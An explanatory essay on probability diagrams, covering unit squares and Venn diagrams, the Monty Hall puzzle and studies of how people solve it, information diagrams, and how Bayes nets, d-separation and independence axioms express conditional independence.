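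A unit square is divided into two vertical strips, one for the over-sixties, which takes up a quarter of the width, and one for everyone else. In the independent case, Monday fills 10/30 of the first strip and 30/90 of the second. Both fractions equal 1/3, so a single straight line across the square marks the height of both Monday rectangles. In the dependent case, Monday fills 20/30 of the first strip and 20/90 of the second, so the line drops from 2/3 of the square's height to 2/9.

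Oldford and Cherry, whose diagrams use these proportions, compare the strips to two chambers of a water tank. Removing the barrier between them lets water standing at 2/3 and 2/9 settle at 1/3, the overall share of patients who come on Monday. If the water was already level, removing the barrier changes nothing.

The same square can have Monday along the bottom. In the dependent case, the over-sixties then fill half of the Monday strip (20 of 40) and an eighth of the other strip (10 of 80). The rectangle for over-sixties who come on Monday changes from 1/4 by 2/3 to 1/3 by 1/2, but its area is still 1/6. For Oldford and Cherry, Bayes' rule is this equality of areas.

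Suppose the clinic never sees over-sixties on Mondays. The two events are then mutually exclusive, and a Venn diagram shows them as separate circles. Oldford and Cherry point out that separate circles could equally suggest unrelated events, and that some students still confuse mutual exclusivity with independence even after a careful explanation. These events are strongly dependent, because knowing that a patient is over sixty rules out a Monday visit. In the unit square, the over-sixties' strip has no Monday rectangle, while Monday fills 4/9 of the other strip. Readers are unlikely to mistake this for the level line that independent events would produce.

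A level line shows independence only for the groups drawn as strips. In the earlier independent case, suppose the 90 younger patients consist of 60 aged thirty to sixty, 15 of whom come on Monday, and 30 under thirty, 15 of whom also come on Monday. With three strips, the Monday rectangles have heights of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/2. Being over sixty is still independent of coming on Monday, but age group is not. Merging the two younger strips hides this, because their combined Monday height is 1/3. Oldford and Cherry use a similar example to distinguish the independence of two events from the independence of two variables, which requires the line to be level across every strip.

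### In defence of Venn diagrams

A Venn diagram can be drawn to scale. In a box of area 1, the clinic's circles would have areas of 1/4 and 1/3, with an overlap of 1/12 if the events are independent and 1/6 in the dependent case. The two cases now look different, but independence is still hard to recognise, because the reader has to judge that the overlap takes up the same fraction of the first circle as the second circle does of the box, which is one third.

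Straight edges make this comparison easy. If one event is a vertical strip of a unit square and the other is a horizontal band, their overlap is a rectangle whose area is the product of their probabilities, as independence requires. A defender of Venn diagrams could call this unit square a Venn diagram with better shapes. Oldford and Cherry found one labelled "Venn diagram" in a 1972 book by Edwards, and they call the label unfortunate. The dispute is partly about a name. However, the unit square makes independence visible because its rectangles share a baseline, which the rules for Venn diagrams don't require.

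An unscaled Venn diagram is enough for some probability questions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reports that 80% to 90% of people chose the second answer, which cannot be more probable than the first. It also cites an experiment in which a Venn diagram made this error substantially less common. The diagram doesn't need to be drawn to scale because the overlap between bank tellers and feminists lies inside the bank tellers' circle, whatever its size.

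When nobody knows how large the overlap is, an unscaled diagram is also less misleading than a unit square, which must be drawn with a specific height for every rectangle.

### The Monty Hall puzzle

The answer to the Monty Hall puzzle depends on the host's rule for choosing a door, which the contestant can't see by looking at the doors. A car is equally likely to be behind door A, B or C, with goats behind the other two. The contestant picks A. The host, who knows where the car is, must open one of the other doors to show a goat, choosing at random if both hide goats. He opens C. Should the contestant switch to B?

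If the car is behind A, the host had a choice, and the probability that he would open C is 1/2. If it is behind B, he had to open C, so the probability is 1. If it is behind C, the probability is 0. Such probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis are known as likelihoods. With a base rate of 1/3 for each door, Bayes' rule gives

P(car behind B | host opens C) = (1 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/3) = 2/3

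and leaves 1/3 for A. The contestant should switch.

In *Probability, problems, and paradoxes pictured by eikosograms*, Oldford (2003) draws the same calculation as a unit square. The square has three strips of equal width, one for each position of the car, and a shaded bar in each strip shows how often the host opens the door in question when the car is in that position. With the doors named as above, the bars have heights of 1/2, 1 and 0. The bar for B has twice the area of the bar for A, so the car is twice as likely to be behind B.

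The host might instead open B or C at random and happen to show a goat behind C. The contestant sees the same thing, but the likelihoods are different. The host had only a 1/2 probability of opening C if the car is behind B, and he could not have shown a goat behind C if the car is there.

| Position of the car | Host has to show a goat | Host opens B or C at random |
|---|---|---|
| A (the contestant's door) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
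| B | 1 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior probability of B | 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the unit square, the bar for B shrinks to the height of the bar for A, and switching no longer helps. Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, treat how the host decides as critical to the correct answer.

A reader can also use the square without knowing the host's whole rule. Suppose the host always shows a goat, but opens C with unknown probability p when the car is behind A. The bar for A then has height p, and the probability that the car is behind A is p / (1 + p). Oldford observes that the bar for A can't be taller than the bar for B, which fills its strip. The contestant's door therefore has at most a 1/2 probability of hiding the car. It is more obvious from the picture than from the formula that switching can't reduce her chances.

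Neither notation helps someone who leaves out the host's rule. In algebra, the tempting shortcut is to condition on the fact that the car is not behind C:

P(car behind A | car not behind C) = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2

The arithmetic is correct, but the condition is incomplete, because the contestant also knows that the host chose to open C. The corresponding drawing has three equal strips with C crossed out, leaving two of equal size. Neth and colleagues similarly point out that once someone has set up a 2×2 table with two equally likely options, every way of reading it gives 50%.

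A drawing with bars can also give the wrong answer if it doesn't account for the contestant's choice. Before she chooses, it seems natural to split each strip equally between the two doors that hide goats. If she then picks A and the host opens C, the bars for A and B both have height 1/2, and the answer is again 1/2. This is wrong because the split for B still includes the host opening A, which he can't do once she has picked it.

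### Experiments on the puzzle

In *The Psychology of the Monty Hall Problem* (2003), Krauss and Wang ran experiments to find a presentation that would let people work out the answer themselves. Their guided version changed four things: it asked participants to take the host's point of view, did not say which door he opened, prompted them to consider each possible position of the car, and asked in how many of three cases the contestant would win. It also included a drawing of three closed doors with the contestant's choice marked.

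To be scored as correct, participants had to state the 2/3 probability and show how they got it. Kemmann (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang*, reports that 38% of the 34 people who read the guided version in the original study did so, compared with 3% of the 67 who read a standard one. Kemmann's own online study, with 75 usable participants, found a smaller difference in the same direction. An earlier attempt had only 19 usable participants, and nobody in either group gave a correct justification. Bad luck alone probably doesn't explain that result, because if each of the 11 people who read the guided version had had a 38% chance of success, all of them would have failed only about once in 200 attempts. Kemmann suspects that participants' inability to submit sketches or formulas contributed.

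Because Krauss and Wang changed everything at once, this comparison can't show what the drawing contributed. Another of their experiments compared a pictorial explanation with three arrangements, one for each position of the car, and one with six, which also showed the host's possible choices. People did better with three. Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson (2015), in *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)*, suggest a simple reason, that the question may have asked for an answer "out of 3", which participants could copy straight from the simpler picture. They also describe a later experiment, on a card-game version of the puzzle, that varied the wording and the picture separately. Explaining the puzzle by counting six imagined games worked better than using phrases such as "half of the times", while adding a diagram made no difference.

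Wilcox (2024), in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, objects that the explanation with three arrangements gives the right answer for the wrong reason, because it ignores the likelihoods. To demonstrate this, he invented a host who prefers the door further to the left. If the contestant picks A and the car is there, this host opens C only 10% of the time. When he does open C, the car is almost certainly behind B. The three base rates are equal and cancel, which leaves only the likelihoods:

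1 / (1/10 + 1 + 0) = 10/11

Wilcox explained the original puzzle to groups of 25 people in different ways and then gave them the new one. In the group that had seen the three arrangements, one person answered correctly, the same as in a group given no explanation, and 12 repeated the old answer of 1/3 and 2/3. Nine answered correctly in a group that had learnt to imagine a series of games and divide them up by the likelihoods. For the original puzzle, that means imagining 30 games, 10 for each position of the car. The host opens C in 5 of the games with the car behind A, all 10 with it behind B and none with it behind C, so the car is behind B in 10 of the 15 games in which he opens C. These counts are natural frequencies, and they correspond to the areas of the three bars.

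The three arrangements correctly give the probability that a contestant wins if she plans to switch whichever door the host opens. Even with Wilcox's biased host, she wins two games in three, because her first choice is wrong two times in three. Her probability of winning by switching is 10/11 when the host opens C and 10/19 when he opens B, and the average is 2/3 when weighted by how often he opens each door. The error is to use this average as the probability after the host has opened a particular door.

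Some people know the heights of the bars but don't use them to compare the doors. In another of Wilcox's experiments, 40 of the 50 people without training could say that the host would open C with probability 50% if the car was behind A and 100% if it was behind B, but did not conclude that B was the more likely door. A unit square might help these people because it shows the comparison they didn't make. It would help less with other mistakes. In *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma*, Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues (2018) found possible causes of error at every phase of the game, any one of which is enough to produce a wrong answer.

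### Two coins and an area of minus one

Three variables can be dependent even when every pair of them is independent. For example, suppose X and Y record the tosses of two fair coins, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and Z is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Z is the exclusive-or of X and Y, and the four equally likely results for X, Y and Z are 000, 011, 101 and 110.

Any two of these bits are independent. Someone who learns that X is 1 still can't tell whether Z is 0 or 1, because that depends on the other coin. But any two bits determine the third, so the three are not independent as a group.

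A unit square for any pair of the bits has two strips of equal width, both half full, and the level line correctly shows that the pair is independent. The squares for the three pairs do not show that the bits are connected. The connection appears only in a square for all three, with Z on the vertical axis and a strip for each combination of X and Y. Its four strips are empty, full, full and empty.

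A plain Venn diagram does rather well here. Each of the three circles represents one bit being 1, and shading rules out the centre and the three regions that lie in only one circle. The reader can see that either two of the bits are 1 or none is. The same diagram cannot be drawn to scale with circles, because each circle would have to share half its area with each of the others without any point lying in all three. Three equal circles that overlap this much always have a region in common.

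An information diagram uses circles to show uncertainty instead of events. The area of each circle represents the entropy of a variable, which measures how uncertain its value is. Entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The overlap of two circles represents the mutual information of the two variables, written I(X; Y), which is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

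With two variables, this works like any other picture of overlapping areas. With three, the overlap of X and Y has two parts, one inside the circle for Z and one outside it. The part outside is the information that X and Y share when Z is already known, I(X; Y | Z). The central region is whatever remains:

centre = I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | Z)

For the coins, I(X; Y) is 0 because the tosses are independent. Once Z is known, X determines Y, so I(X; Y | Z) is 1 bit. The centre is therefore 0 − 1 = −1 bit.

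The other regions are consistent with a centre of −1 bit. Each region shared by exactly two circles is 1 bit, and each region that belongs to one circle alone is 0. A whole circle adds up to 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and the whole diagram adds up to 3 − 1 = 2 bits, the uncertainty of two tosses. These sums are correct, but nobody can draw a region with an area of −1. Reversing the sign by convention doesn't help, because if X, Y and Z were three copies of the same toss, the centre would be +1 bit.

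Someone who ignores the labels and trusts the areas will immediately draw the wrong conclusion. The circles for X and Y overlap, which would normally mean that the coins share information, but the overlap consists of +1 and −1, which sum to zero. Scaled diagrams of events never have this problem, because no probability is negative.

### More variables, more strips

Unit squares remain correct as the number of variables grows, but they get harder to read. For the two mammograms, the vertical axis can show the result of the second test, with one strip for each combination of cancer status and first result. The two strips for women with cancer are both filled to 80%, and the two for women without it to 9.6%. The equal heights within each group show that the tests are conditionally independent given cancer status. Without cancer status, only two strips remain, filled to about 15% for women whose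 first result was positive and 10% for the rest, which shows that the two tests are dependent.

With three variables, the reader also has to check the widths of the strips. In an example from Oldford and Cherry, Y fills exactly a third of every strip, so the line across the square is level. When Z is "yes", the strips for X "yes" and X "no" have widths of 1/4 and 1/8. When Z is "no", the widths are 1/4 and 3/8. X is therefore "yes" two thirds of the time when Z is "yes", but two fifths of the time when Z is "no". X and Z are dependent, but the level line doesn't show this. Putting X or Z on the vertical axis would show a step. Oldford and Cherry count nine ways to arrange three variables, though a reader doesn't always need all of them.

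The number of strips, like the number of branches in a tree, doubles with each yes-or-no variable added along the bottom. A square showing a woman's tenth test result, given her cancer status and nine earlier results, needs 1,024 strips, which average a tenth of a millimetre across if the square is ten centimetres wide. To see that the tenth test is conditionally independent of the others given cancer status, the reader would have to check that all 512 strips on one side of the square are level with each other, and that the 512 on the other side are too.

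## Reading independence from a graph

A Bayes net for cancer and ten tests needs only eleven nodes and ten arrows, one from cancer to each test, while the unit square needs 1,024 strips. The graph shows that the tests are conditionally independent given cancer status, and a reader can see this without knowing any probabilities. But she needs a rule for reading the graph, because two variables with no arrow between them may still be dependent, and two independent variables can become dependent when she learns the value of a third.

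### What a Bayes net states

A Bayes net consists of variables and arrows, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. The parents of a variable are those with arrows pointing into it. Its descendants are all the variables a reader can reach from it by following arrows forwards. The graph states that the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its parents:

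P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Li (2024), in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies*, gives the equivalent condition that each variable, given its parents, is conditionally independent of every other variable that is not its descendant.

For cancer and ten tests, the product requires 21 probabilities: the base rate and two rates for each test. An unrestricted joint distribution over the same eleven yes-or-no variables requires 2,047.

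The saving comes entirely from the missing arrows. The product P(X) × P(Y | X) × P(Z | X, Y) is correct for any three variables. Its graph has an arrow from X to Y and arrows from both to Z. Adding another arrow would create a loop, and the graph places no restriction on how the variables depend on each other. An arrow allows two variables to be dependent but doesn't require it.

### Chains, forks and colliders

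Two arrows can join three variables in three ways. The examples in this table come from the blog post *Bayesian networks and causality*. The SAT is an American college admissions test.

| Pattern | Example | If Z is unknown, X and Y | If Z is known, X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → Z → Y | Studying → SAT score → scholarship | can be dependent | are independent |
| Fork, X ← Z → Y | Fever ← flu → sore throat | can be dependent | are independent |
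| Collider, X → Z ← Y | Rush hour → traffic jam ← bad weather | are independent | can be dependent |

The difference follows from the factorisations. For the fork, the joint distribution is P(Z) × P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z). Dividing by P(Z) leaves P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z), so X and Y are independent given Z. For the collider, the joint distribution is P(X) × P(Y) × P(Z | X, Y). Summing over all values of Z turns the last factor into 1 and leaves P(X) × P(Y), so X and Y are independent. If Z is known, the last factor stays, and because it contains both X and Y, it can make them dependent.

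### Two coins and a bell

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings if either lands heads. In the graph, both coins are parents of the bell, which makes the bell a collider. Before anyone knows whether the bell rang, the four results HH, HT, TH and TT are equally likely, so knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict the other.

The bell rings, which rules out TT. The first coin is heads in two of the three remaining cases, so its probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone then reveals that the second coin is heads. Only HH and TH remain, so the probability that the first coin is heads returns to 1/2. If the second coin had been tails, the first must have been heads for the bell to ring.

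For someone who has heard the bell, the coins are dependent, because learning about the second coin changes the probability for the first from 2/3 back to 1/2. The second coin is enough to explain the bell, so the bell is no longer evidence about the first. The coins are dependent in this way even though neither affects the other.

Indirect evidence about a collider has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose a dog always barks when the bell rings and barks half the time when it doesn't. The probability of a bark is 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. A listener who hears only the dog should assign the first coin a probability of heads of (1/2) / (7/8) = 4/7. If she then learns that the second coin is heads, that probability falls to 1/2.

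*Bayesian networks and causality* gives another example of explaining away, using invented frequencies. If a driver is in a traffic jam, the probability that there has been an accident is about 32%, but it falls to about 18% if it is also rush hour. The same post shows how a collider can distort a survey. If a college admits people for academic or athletic ability, these abilities may be negatively correlated among its students even though they are unrelated in the population.

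### The d-separation test

Larger graphs combine these patterns. The d-separation test (d for "directional") checks whether a graph guarantees that X and Y are conditionally independent given a set of variables Z.

1. List every path between X and Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path may not visit a variable twice.
2. Look at each variable between the two ends of a path. It is a collider on that path if both of the path's arrows point into it.
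3. A variable that is not a collider blocks the path if it is in Z. A collider blocks the path unless it, or one of its descendants, is in Z. One blocking variable is enough.
4. If every path is blocked, Z d-separates X from Y, and the graph guarantees that they are conditionally independent given Z. If even one path is open, it doesn't.

In *On the Logic of Causal Models* (1988, online 2013), Geiger and Pearl apply the test to a graph with five numbered variables. The paper also has an example about rain, a broken pipe and a wet pavement, and adding a season to this example produces the same graph:

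S → B, S → R, B → W, R → W, W → F

S is the season, B is whether a pipe has burst, R is whether it has rained, W is whether the pavement is wet, and F is whether someone has fallen on it. Frost bursts pipes in winter, and rain also varies with the season.

| Variables | Known | Paths | Does the graph guarantee independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and R | nothing | B ← S → R is open | No |
| B and R | S | S blocks B ← S → R; W, a collider, blocks B → W ← R | Yes |
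| B and R | S and F | B → W ← R is open, because F is a descendant of W | No |
| S and F | B | B blocks S → B → W → F, but S → R → W → F is open | No |
| S and F | B and R | B blocks one path and R the other | Yes |

Whether W is a collider depends on the path. W is a collider on B → W ← R, where two arrows meet at it, but not on B → W → F. Learning that the pavement is wet therefore opens the first path and blocks the second. Someone who treats W as a collider on every path will get some answers wrong.

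Listing paths is practical only for small graphs. A chain of ten diamonds like the one formed by S, B, R and W, each starting where the last ends, has 40 arrows but 1,024 paths from one end to the other. A computer can avoid listing them by recording which variables it has reached and from which direction. The running time of the algorithm Li describes grows only in proportion to the number of arrows.

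### The same answer from the factorisation

According to the test, the season and a fall are conditionally independent given B and R. Algebra can establish this too. The graph's factorisation is

P(S, B, R, W, F) = P(S) × P(B | S) × P(R | S) × P(W | B, R) × P(F | W)

The question doesn't mention the pavement, so the next step is to add up over the values of W, written w. The first three factors don't contain W and can stay outside the sum:

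P(S, B, R, F) = P(S) × P(B | S) × P(R | S) × Σ P(w | B, R) × P(F | w)

Adding up over F as well turns the whole sum into 1:

P(S, B, R) = P(S) × P(B | S) × P(R | S)

Dividing the first result by the second gives

P(F | S, B, R) = Σ P(w | B, R) × P(F | w)

The right-hand side doesn't contain S, so for any given B and R, the probability of a fall is the same in every season.

The first sum is the step most likely to go wrong, because W appears in two factors. Someone who remembers that the probabilities of wet and dry add up to 1 may delete P(W | B, R) and be left with P(F | W), which still contains W even though the sum was supposed to remove it. Writing P(R) instead of P(R | S) at the start would also be a mistake, but the answer would still be right because the factor cancels in the division. However, that mistake would wrongly make rain independent of burst pipes.

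In return for the extra work, the last line is a formula for the probability of a fall. The d-separation test can't supply one.

### The same answer from four rules

Another kind of algebra uses statements of the form X ⊥⊥ Y | Z instead of probabilities. *Semigraphoids are Two-Antecedental Approximations of Stochastic Conditional Independence Models* (1994, online 2013), by Studený, lists four rules, called the semi-graphoid axioms, for deriving one such statement from others. Each letter can stand for a set of variables.

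- Symmetry: if X ⊥⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥⊥ X | Z.
- Decomposition: if X ⊥⊥ {Y, V} | Z, then X ⊥⊥ Y | Z.
- Weak union: if X ⊥⊥ {Y, V} | Z, then X ⊥⊥ Y | {Z, V}.
- Contraction: if X ⊥⊥ Y | {Z, V} and X ⊥⊥ V | Z, then X ⊥⊥ {Y, V} | Z.

The starting statements come from the graph. If its variables are ordered with parents before children, each is conditionally independent of all the earlier ones given its parents. For the pavement graph, this gives R ⊥⊥ B | S, W ⊥⊥ S | {B, R} and F ⊥⊥ {S, B, R} | W. The proof needs the last two.

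| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F ⊥⊥ {S, B, R} \| W | Starting statement |
| 2 | F ⊥⊥ S \| {W, B, R} | Weak union, from 1 |
| 3 | S ⊥⊥ F \| {W, B, R} | Symmetry, from 2 |
| 4 | W ⊥⊥ S \| {B, R} | Starting statement |
| 5 | S ⊥⊥ W \| {B, R} | Symmetry, from 4 |
| 6 | S ⊥⊥ {F, W} \| {B, R} | Contraction, from 3 and 5 |
| 7 | S ⊥⊥ F \| {B, R} | Decomposition, from 6 |

Each line is easy to check, but someone has to find the right ones. Decomposition also applies to line 1 and gives F ⊥⊥ S | W, which is true but doesn't help. A person who fails to find a proof also can't tell whether the statement is false or she hasn't looked hard enough, whereas the graph test always ends with an answer. Some proofs are also very long. Studený's *Contribution of František Matúš to the research on conditional independence* (2020) reports Matúš's result that the number of steps can grow exponentially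 with the number of variables.

Weak union is the easiest rule to misuse. It allows V to be moved into the condition only if the original statement included V among the variables independent of X. From B ⊥⊥ R | S, someone might wrongly add W to the condition and write B ⊥⊥ R | {S, W}. The error isn't visible in the notation, but the graph shows that W is a collider between B and R.

People can also make mistakes when writing an independence statement down. Geiger and Pearl put the conditioning variables in the middle, so I(X, Z, Y) means X ⊥⊥ Y | Z. Their text calls rain α, a wet pavement β and slipping γ, and correctly explains that rain and slipping are independent once the state of the pavement is known. But the formula beside it, I(α, γ, β), swaps the last two letters, so it means that rain and the wet pavement are independent given slipping. In a drawing of the chain α → β → γ, the pavement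 is visibly between rain and slipping.

### What the theorems guarantee

The d-separation test is sound, meaning that any independence it finds holds in every distribution that factorises along the graph. Geiger and Pearl credit this theorem to Thomas Verma. Verma also proved that the test finds exactly the statements that the four rules can derive from the graph's starting statements. Anyone who accepts the rules can therefore check an independence on the graph instead of writing out a proof.

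This left open whether the graph implies independences that neither method could find. Geiger and Pearl proved that it does not, so the test is complete as well as sound. They take any statement that fails the test and construct a distribution that factorises along the graph but violates the statement. An open path must exist, so they delete as many other arrows as they can and give the remaining variables a normal distribution. The correlation between two variables is a power of some number ρ if a path without colliders joins them, and zero otherwise. The variables at the two ends of the open path are then dependent, given the variables the statement treats as known.

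To show that all the dependences can occur together, Geiger and Pearl combine the separate distributions for the failed statements into one. They combine two distributions by drawing from each independently and treating the two values of every variable as a pair. An independence holds for the pairs only if it holds in both distributions, so a dependence in either one remains in the combined distribution. Repeating this for every failed statement produces a single distribution whose independences are exactly those the test finds.

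The test is complete only with respect to the graph. *d-Separation* (1989, online 2013) explains that no method that ignores the probabilities can reveal an independence the test misses, because some distribution with the same graph lacks that independence. A particular distribution may still have more independences than the graph implies.

The test's efficiency doesn't extend to calculating probabilities either. Li cites Cooper's proof that calculating the probability of a single variable in a Bayes net is NP-hard, so, as far as anyone knows, the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

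### Arrows that can point either way

X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y all state that X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, and nothing else. Writing the joint probability of X and Z in two ways, as in the derivation of Bayes' rule, turns the first factorisation into that of the fork:

P(X) × P(Z | X) × P(Y | Z) = P(Z) × P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z)

Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and no amount of data on the variables can distinguish between them. Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders with unconnected parents. Gillispie and Perlman use this criterion in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2001, online 2013).

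In the pavement graph, W is such a collider, because no arrow joins B and R. The arrows into W are therefore fixed. The arrow from W to F is also fixed, since reversing it would create new colliders at W. The two arrows at S are not fixed, because replacing the fork with either chain, B → S → R or B ← S ← R, leaves the graph's independences unchanged. In the first chain, a burst pipe causes winter and winter causes rain. A reader can reject that version only because of what she knows about pipes and seasons.

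The number of equivalent graphs varies a lot. If every pair of variables is joined, the arrows can follow any order of the variables, so four variables have 24 such graphs, none of which implies any independence. Gillispie and Perlman counted the equivalence classes for up to ten variables by computer. With ten variables, a class contains fewer than four graphs on average. More than a quarter of the classes contain only one graph, so in those classes the independences determine the direction of every arrow.

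### Independences that the graph omits

Two variables can be independent even when open paths join them in the graph. Suppose a town has burst pipes on 20% of winter days and rain on 30%, independently of each other, and either always makes the pavement wet. The pavement is then wet on 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% of winter days. If no pipes burst in summer and it rains on 44% of days, the pavement is wet equally often in both seasons. The season and the pavement are therefore independent, although two open paths join them. Changing either rainfall figure slightly would make them dependent.

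Graphs can also omit independences that don't rely on such a coincidence. With two fair coins and their exclusive-or, every pair of variables is independent, but a graph that draws the result as a collider shows this only for the two coins. Geiger and Pearl discuss another case, in which a variable's parents determine it completely. If the pavement is wet exactly when a pipe has burst or it has rained, someone who knows B and R also knows W. Learning about a fall then can't change her belief about the pavement, so W and F are conditionally independent given B and R, despite the arrow between them. Geiger and Pearl give an extended test for such variables, in which anything that the known variables determine also blocks a path.

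A graph is wrong if it implies an independence that doesn't hold in the data. It can omit an independence that does hold and still be correct, because an arrow allows a dependence without requiring one. In a Bayes net, removing a doubtful arrow is therefore riskier than keeping it, though every extra arrow makes the graph less informative.

### Patterns that no single graph can express

Some patterns of independence have no matching Bayes net. Suppose A, B, C and D sit in a ring, and their joint probability is a product of four factors, one for each pair of neighbours:

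P(A, B, C, D) = f(A, B) × g(B, C) × h(C, D) × k(D, A)

No factor contains both A and C, so the two are conditionally independent given B and D. Likewise, B and D are conditionally independent given A and C. To express both statements, a Bayes net would need arrows only between neighbours. But the four arrows can't all run round the ring in one direction, because that would form a loop, so two of them must meet at some variable. If they meet at B, then B is a collider between A and C, and learning its value opens the path between them. Wherever the arrows meet, the net can't express one of the two statements.

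Mathematicians have counted how often this happens for four variables. Every pattern is determined by which of 24 elementary statements are true. An elementary statement is a claim that two of the variables are conditionally independent given none, one or both of the others.

| Patterns of independence among four variables | Number |
|---|---|
| All combinations of the 24 elementary statements | 16,777,216 |
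| Combinations that satisfy the four semi-graphoid axioms | 26,424 |
| Patterns that occur in some distribution of discrete variables | 18,478 |
| Patterns that one Bayes net can express exactly | 185 |

Gillispie and Perlman report the 185 equivalence classes, which contain 543 different graphs. *Conditional independence structures over four discrete random variables revisited* (2020), by Studený, gives the figure of 18,478, and *Three Counterexamples on Semigraphoids* gives 26,424. All three counts treat patterns that differ only in which variable is which as separate, so they can be compared fairly. Bayes nets can exactly express 185 of the 18,478 patterns that occur, or 1%.

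The 1% figure shows how specialised the notation is, not how often a Bayes net is right. It counts every pattern equally, whereas the people who draw these graphs usually have some idea of what affects what. A graph can also be correct and useful without including every independence. No other compact notation would cover every pattern either. Geiger and Pearl cite a proof by Verma that the storage needed for an arbitrary pattern grows faster than any fixed power of the number of variables.

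The table also shows that the four algebraic rules are incomplete, because they allow 7,946 patterns that no distribution of discrete variables can produce.

### Why no finite list of rules is enough

In 1988 it still looked as if the four rules might be complete. Geiger and Pearl noted that every known rule about conditional independence followed from them, which supported a conjecture by Pearl and Azaria Paz. Studený refuted it the following year. One of the rules that the four can't derive has three premises:

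if A ⊥⊥ B | C, A ⊥⊥ C | D and A ⊥⊥ D | B, then A ⊥⊥ C | B

Symmetry is the only semi-graphoid axiom that applies to these premises. Decomposition and weak union require a statement with at least two variables on one side. Contraction requires a pair of statements in which one conditioning set contains the other.

The rule follows from mutual information, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent. What B and C together reveal about A is the same whichever comes first:

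I(A; C) + I(A; B | C) = I(A; B) + I(A; C | B)

and therefore

I(A; B | C) − I(A; C | B) = I(A; B) − I(A; C)

The same equation holds for C and D, and for D and B. Adding the three equations cancels everything on the right, because each term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The sum of I(A; B | C), I(A; C | D) and I(A; D | B) therefore equals the sum of I(A; C | B), I(A; D | C) and I(A; B | D). The premises make the first sum zero. Mutual information is never negative, so each term of the second sum is zero too, including I(A; C | B).

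The argument also works for cycles of four or more variables, which gives infinitely many rules. Studený used these cycles in 1992 to prove that no finite list of rules is complete. Nooitgedagt (2008) gives a more readable version of the proof in *Conditional Independence*. Suppose no rule in a finite list has more than m premises, and consider a cycle with more than m. Any single use of a rule leaves out at least one of the cycle's premises. Nooitgedagt shows that nothing new follows from the remaining premises, because some distribution has exactly those independences. The rules on the list therefore cannot derive anything new, although the full set of premises does have further consequences.

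The four original rules can still derive everything that follows from one or two independence statements, as Studený shows in *Semigraphoids are Two-Antecedental Approximations*. For a fixed number of variables, a finite complete list of rules does exist, but finding it is hard. Matúš needed more than five years to settle the case of four variables. In the 2020 paper on four variables, Studený derives the 19 further rules needed for that case from five inequalities about entropy. Even for normal distributions, no finite list is complete for every number of variables, as Sullivant (2007) proved in *Gaussian conditional independence relations have no finite complete characterization*.

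### Questions that no procedure can settle

No general procedure can replace the missing finite list of rules. Li, and independently Kühne and Yashfe, proved that the problem of whether one conditional independence statement follows from others is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. People can still prove many individual cases, such as the three-premise rule.

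The proof assumes no limit on how many values a variable can have. With a limit, the question reduces to polynomial equations in finitely many probabilities, which means a computer can always answer it in principle. But *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (2024) shows that the problem is co-NEXPTIME-hard even if every variable is yes-or-no. In the worst cases, the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the question and can be impractically long.

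A single Bayes net avoids these difficulties by restricting which independence statements it can start from. The variables are placed in one order, and each has one starting statement, about the variables that come before it. D-separation finds every independence that follows from such a list. This fits Stenning and Oberlander's argument that graphics are easier to process because they limit abstraction, though here the reader benefits from the limits on what the graph can express.

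Independence can't always be read directly from two graphs of the same variables. The chain X → Y → Z implies X ⊥⊥ Z | Y, and the collider X → Z ← Y implies X ⊥⊥ Y. If both graphs are true, contraction gives X ⊥⊥ {Y, Z}, so X and Z are independent, which neither graph implies by itself. One rule is enough to find the new independence here, but Li proved that no procedure can decide in general what two Bayes nets on the same variables jointly imply. For some pairs of graphs, the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can't prove the answer. Replacing the two graphs with a better diagram, a table or a longer set of equations would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the question itself.

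## Proofs written in diagrams and the errors found in them

No procedure can decide in general what two Bayes nets jointly imply, but many particular implications have short proofs that can be written as a sequence of graphs. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives rules for turning graphs that are true of a distribution into other graphs that must also be true of it. John Wentworth (username johnswentworth) and David Lorell wanted to know when one agent can express its concepts in terms of another's, as people and AI systems might need to, but the rules hold for any probability distribution.

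### A graph as a line of proof

Textbooks usually build a distribution from a Bayes net by adding a table of probabilities for each variable. A graphical proof instead starts with a distribution and uses a graph to state a property of it. A distribution satisfies a graph if it factorises according to that graph, and it can satisfy many graphs at once. For example, the joint distribution of three independent coin flips satisfies every graph on three variables.

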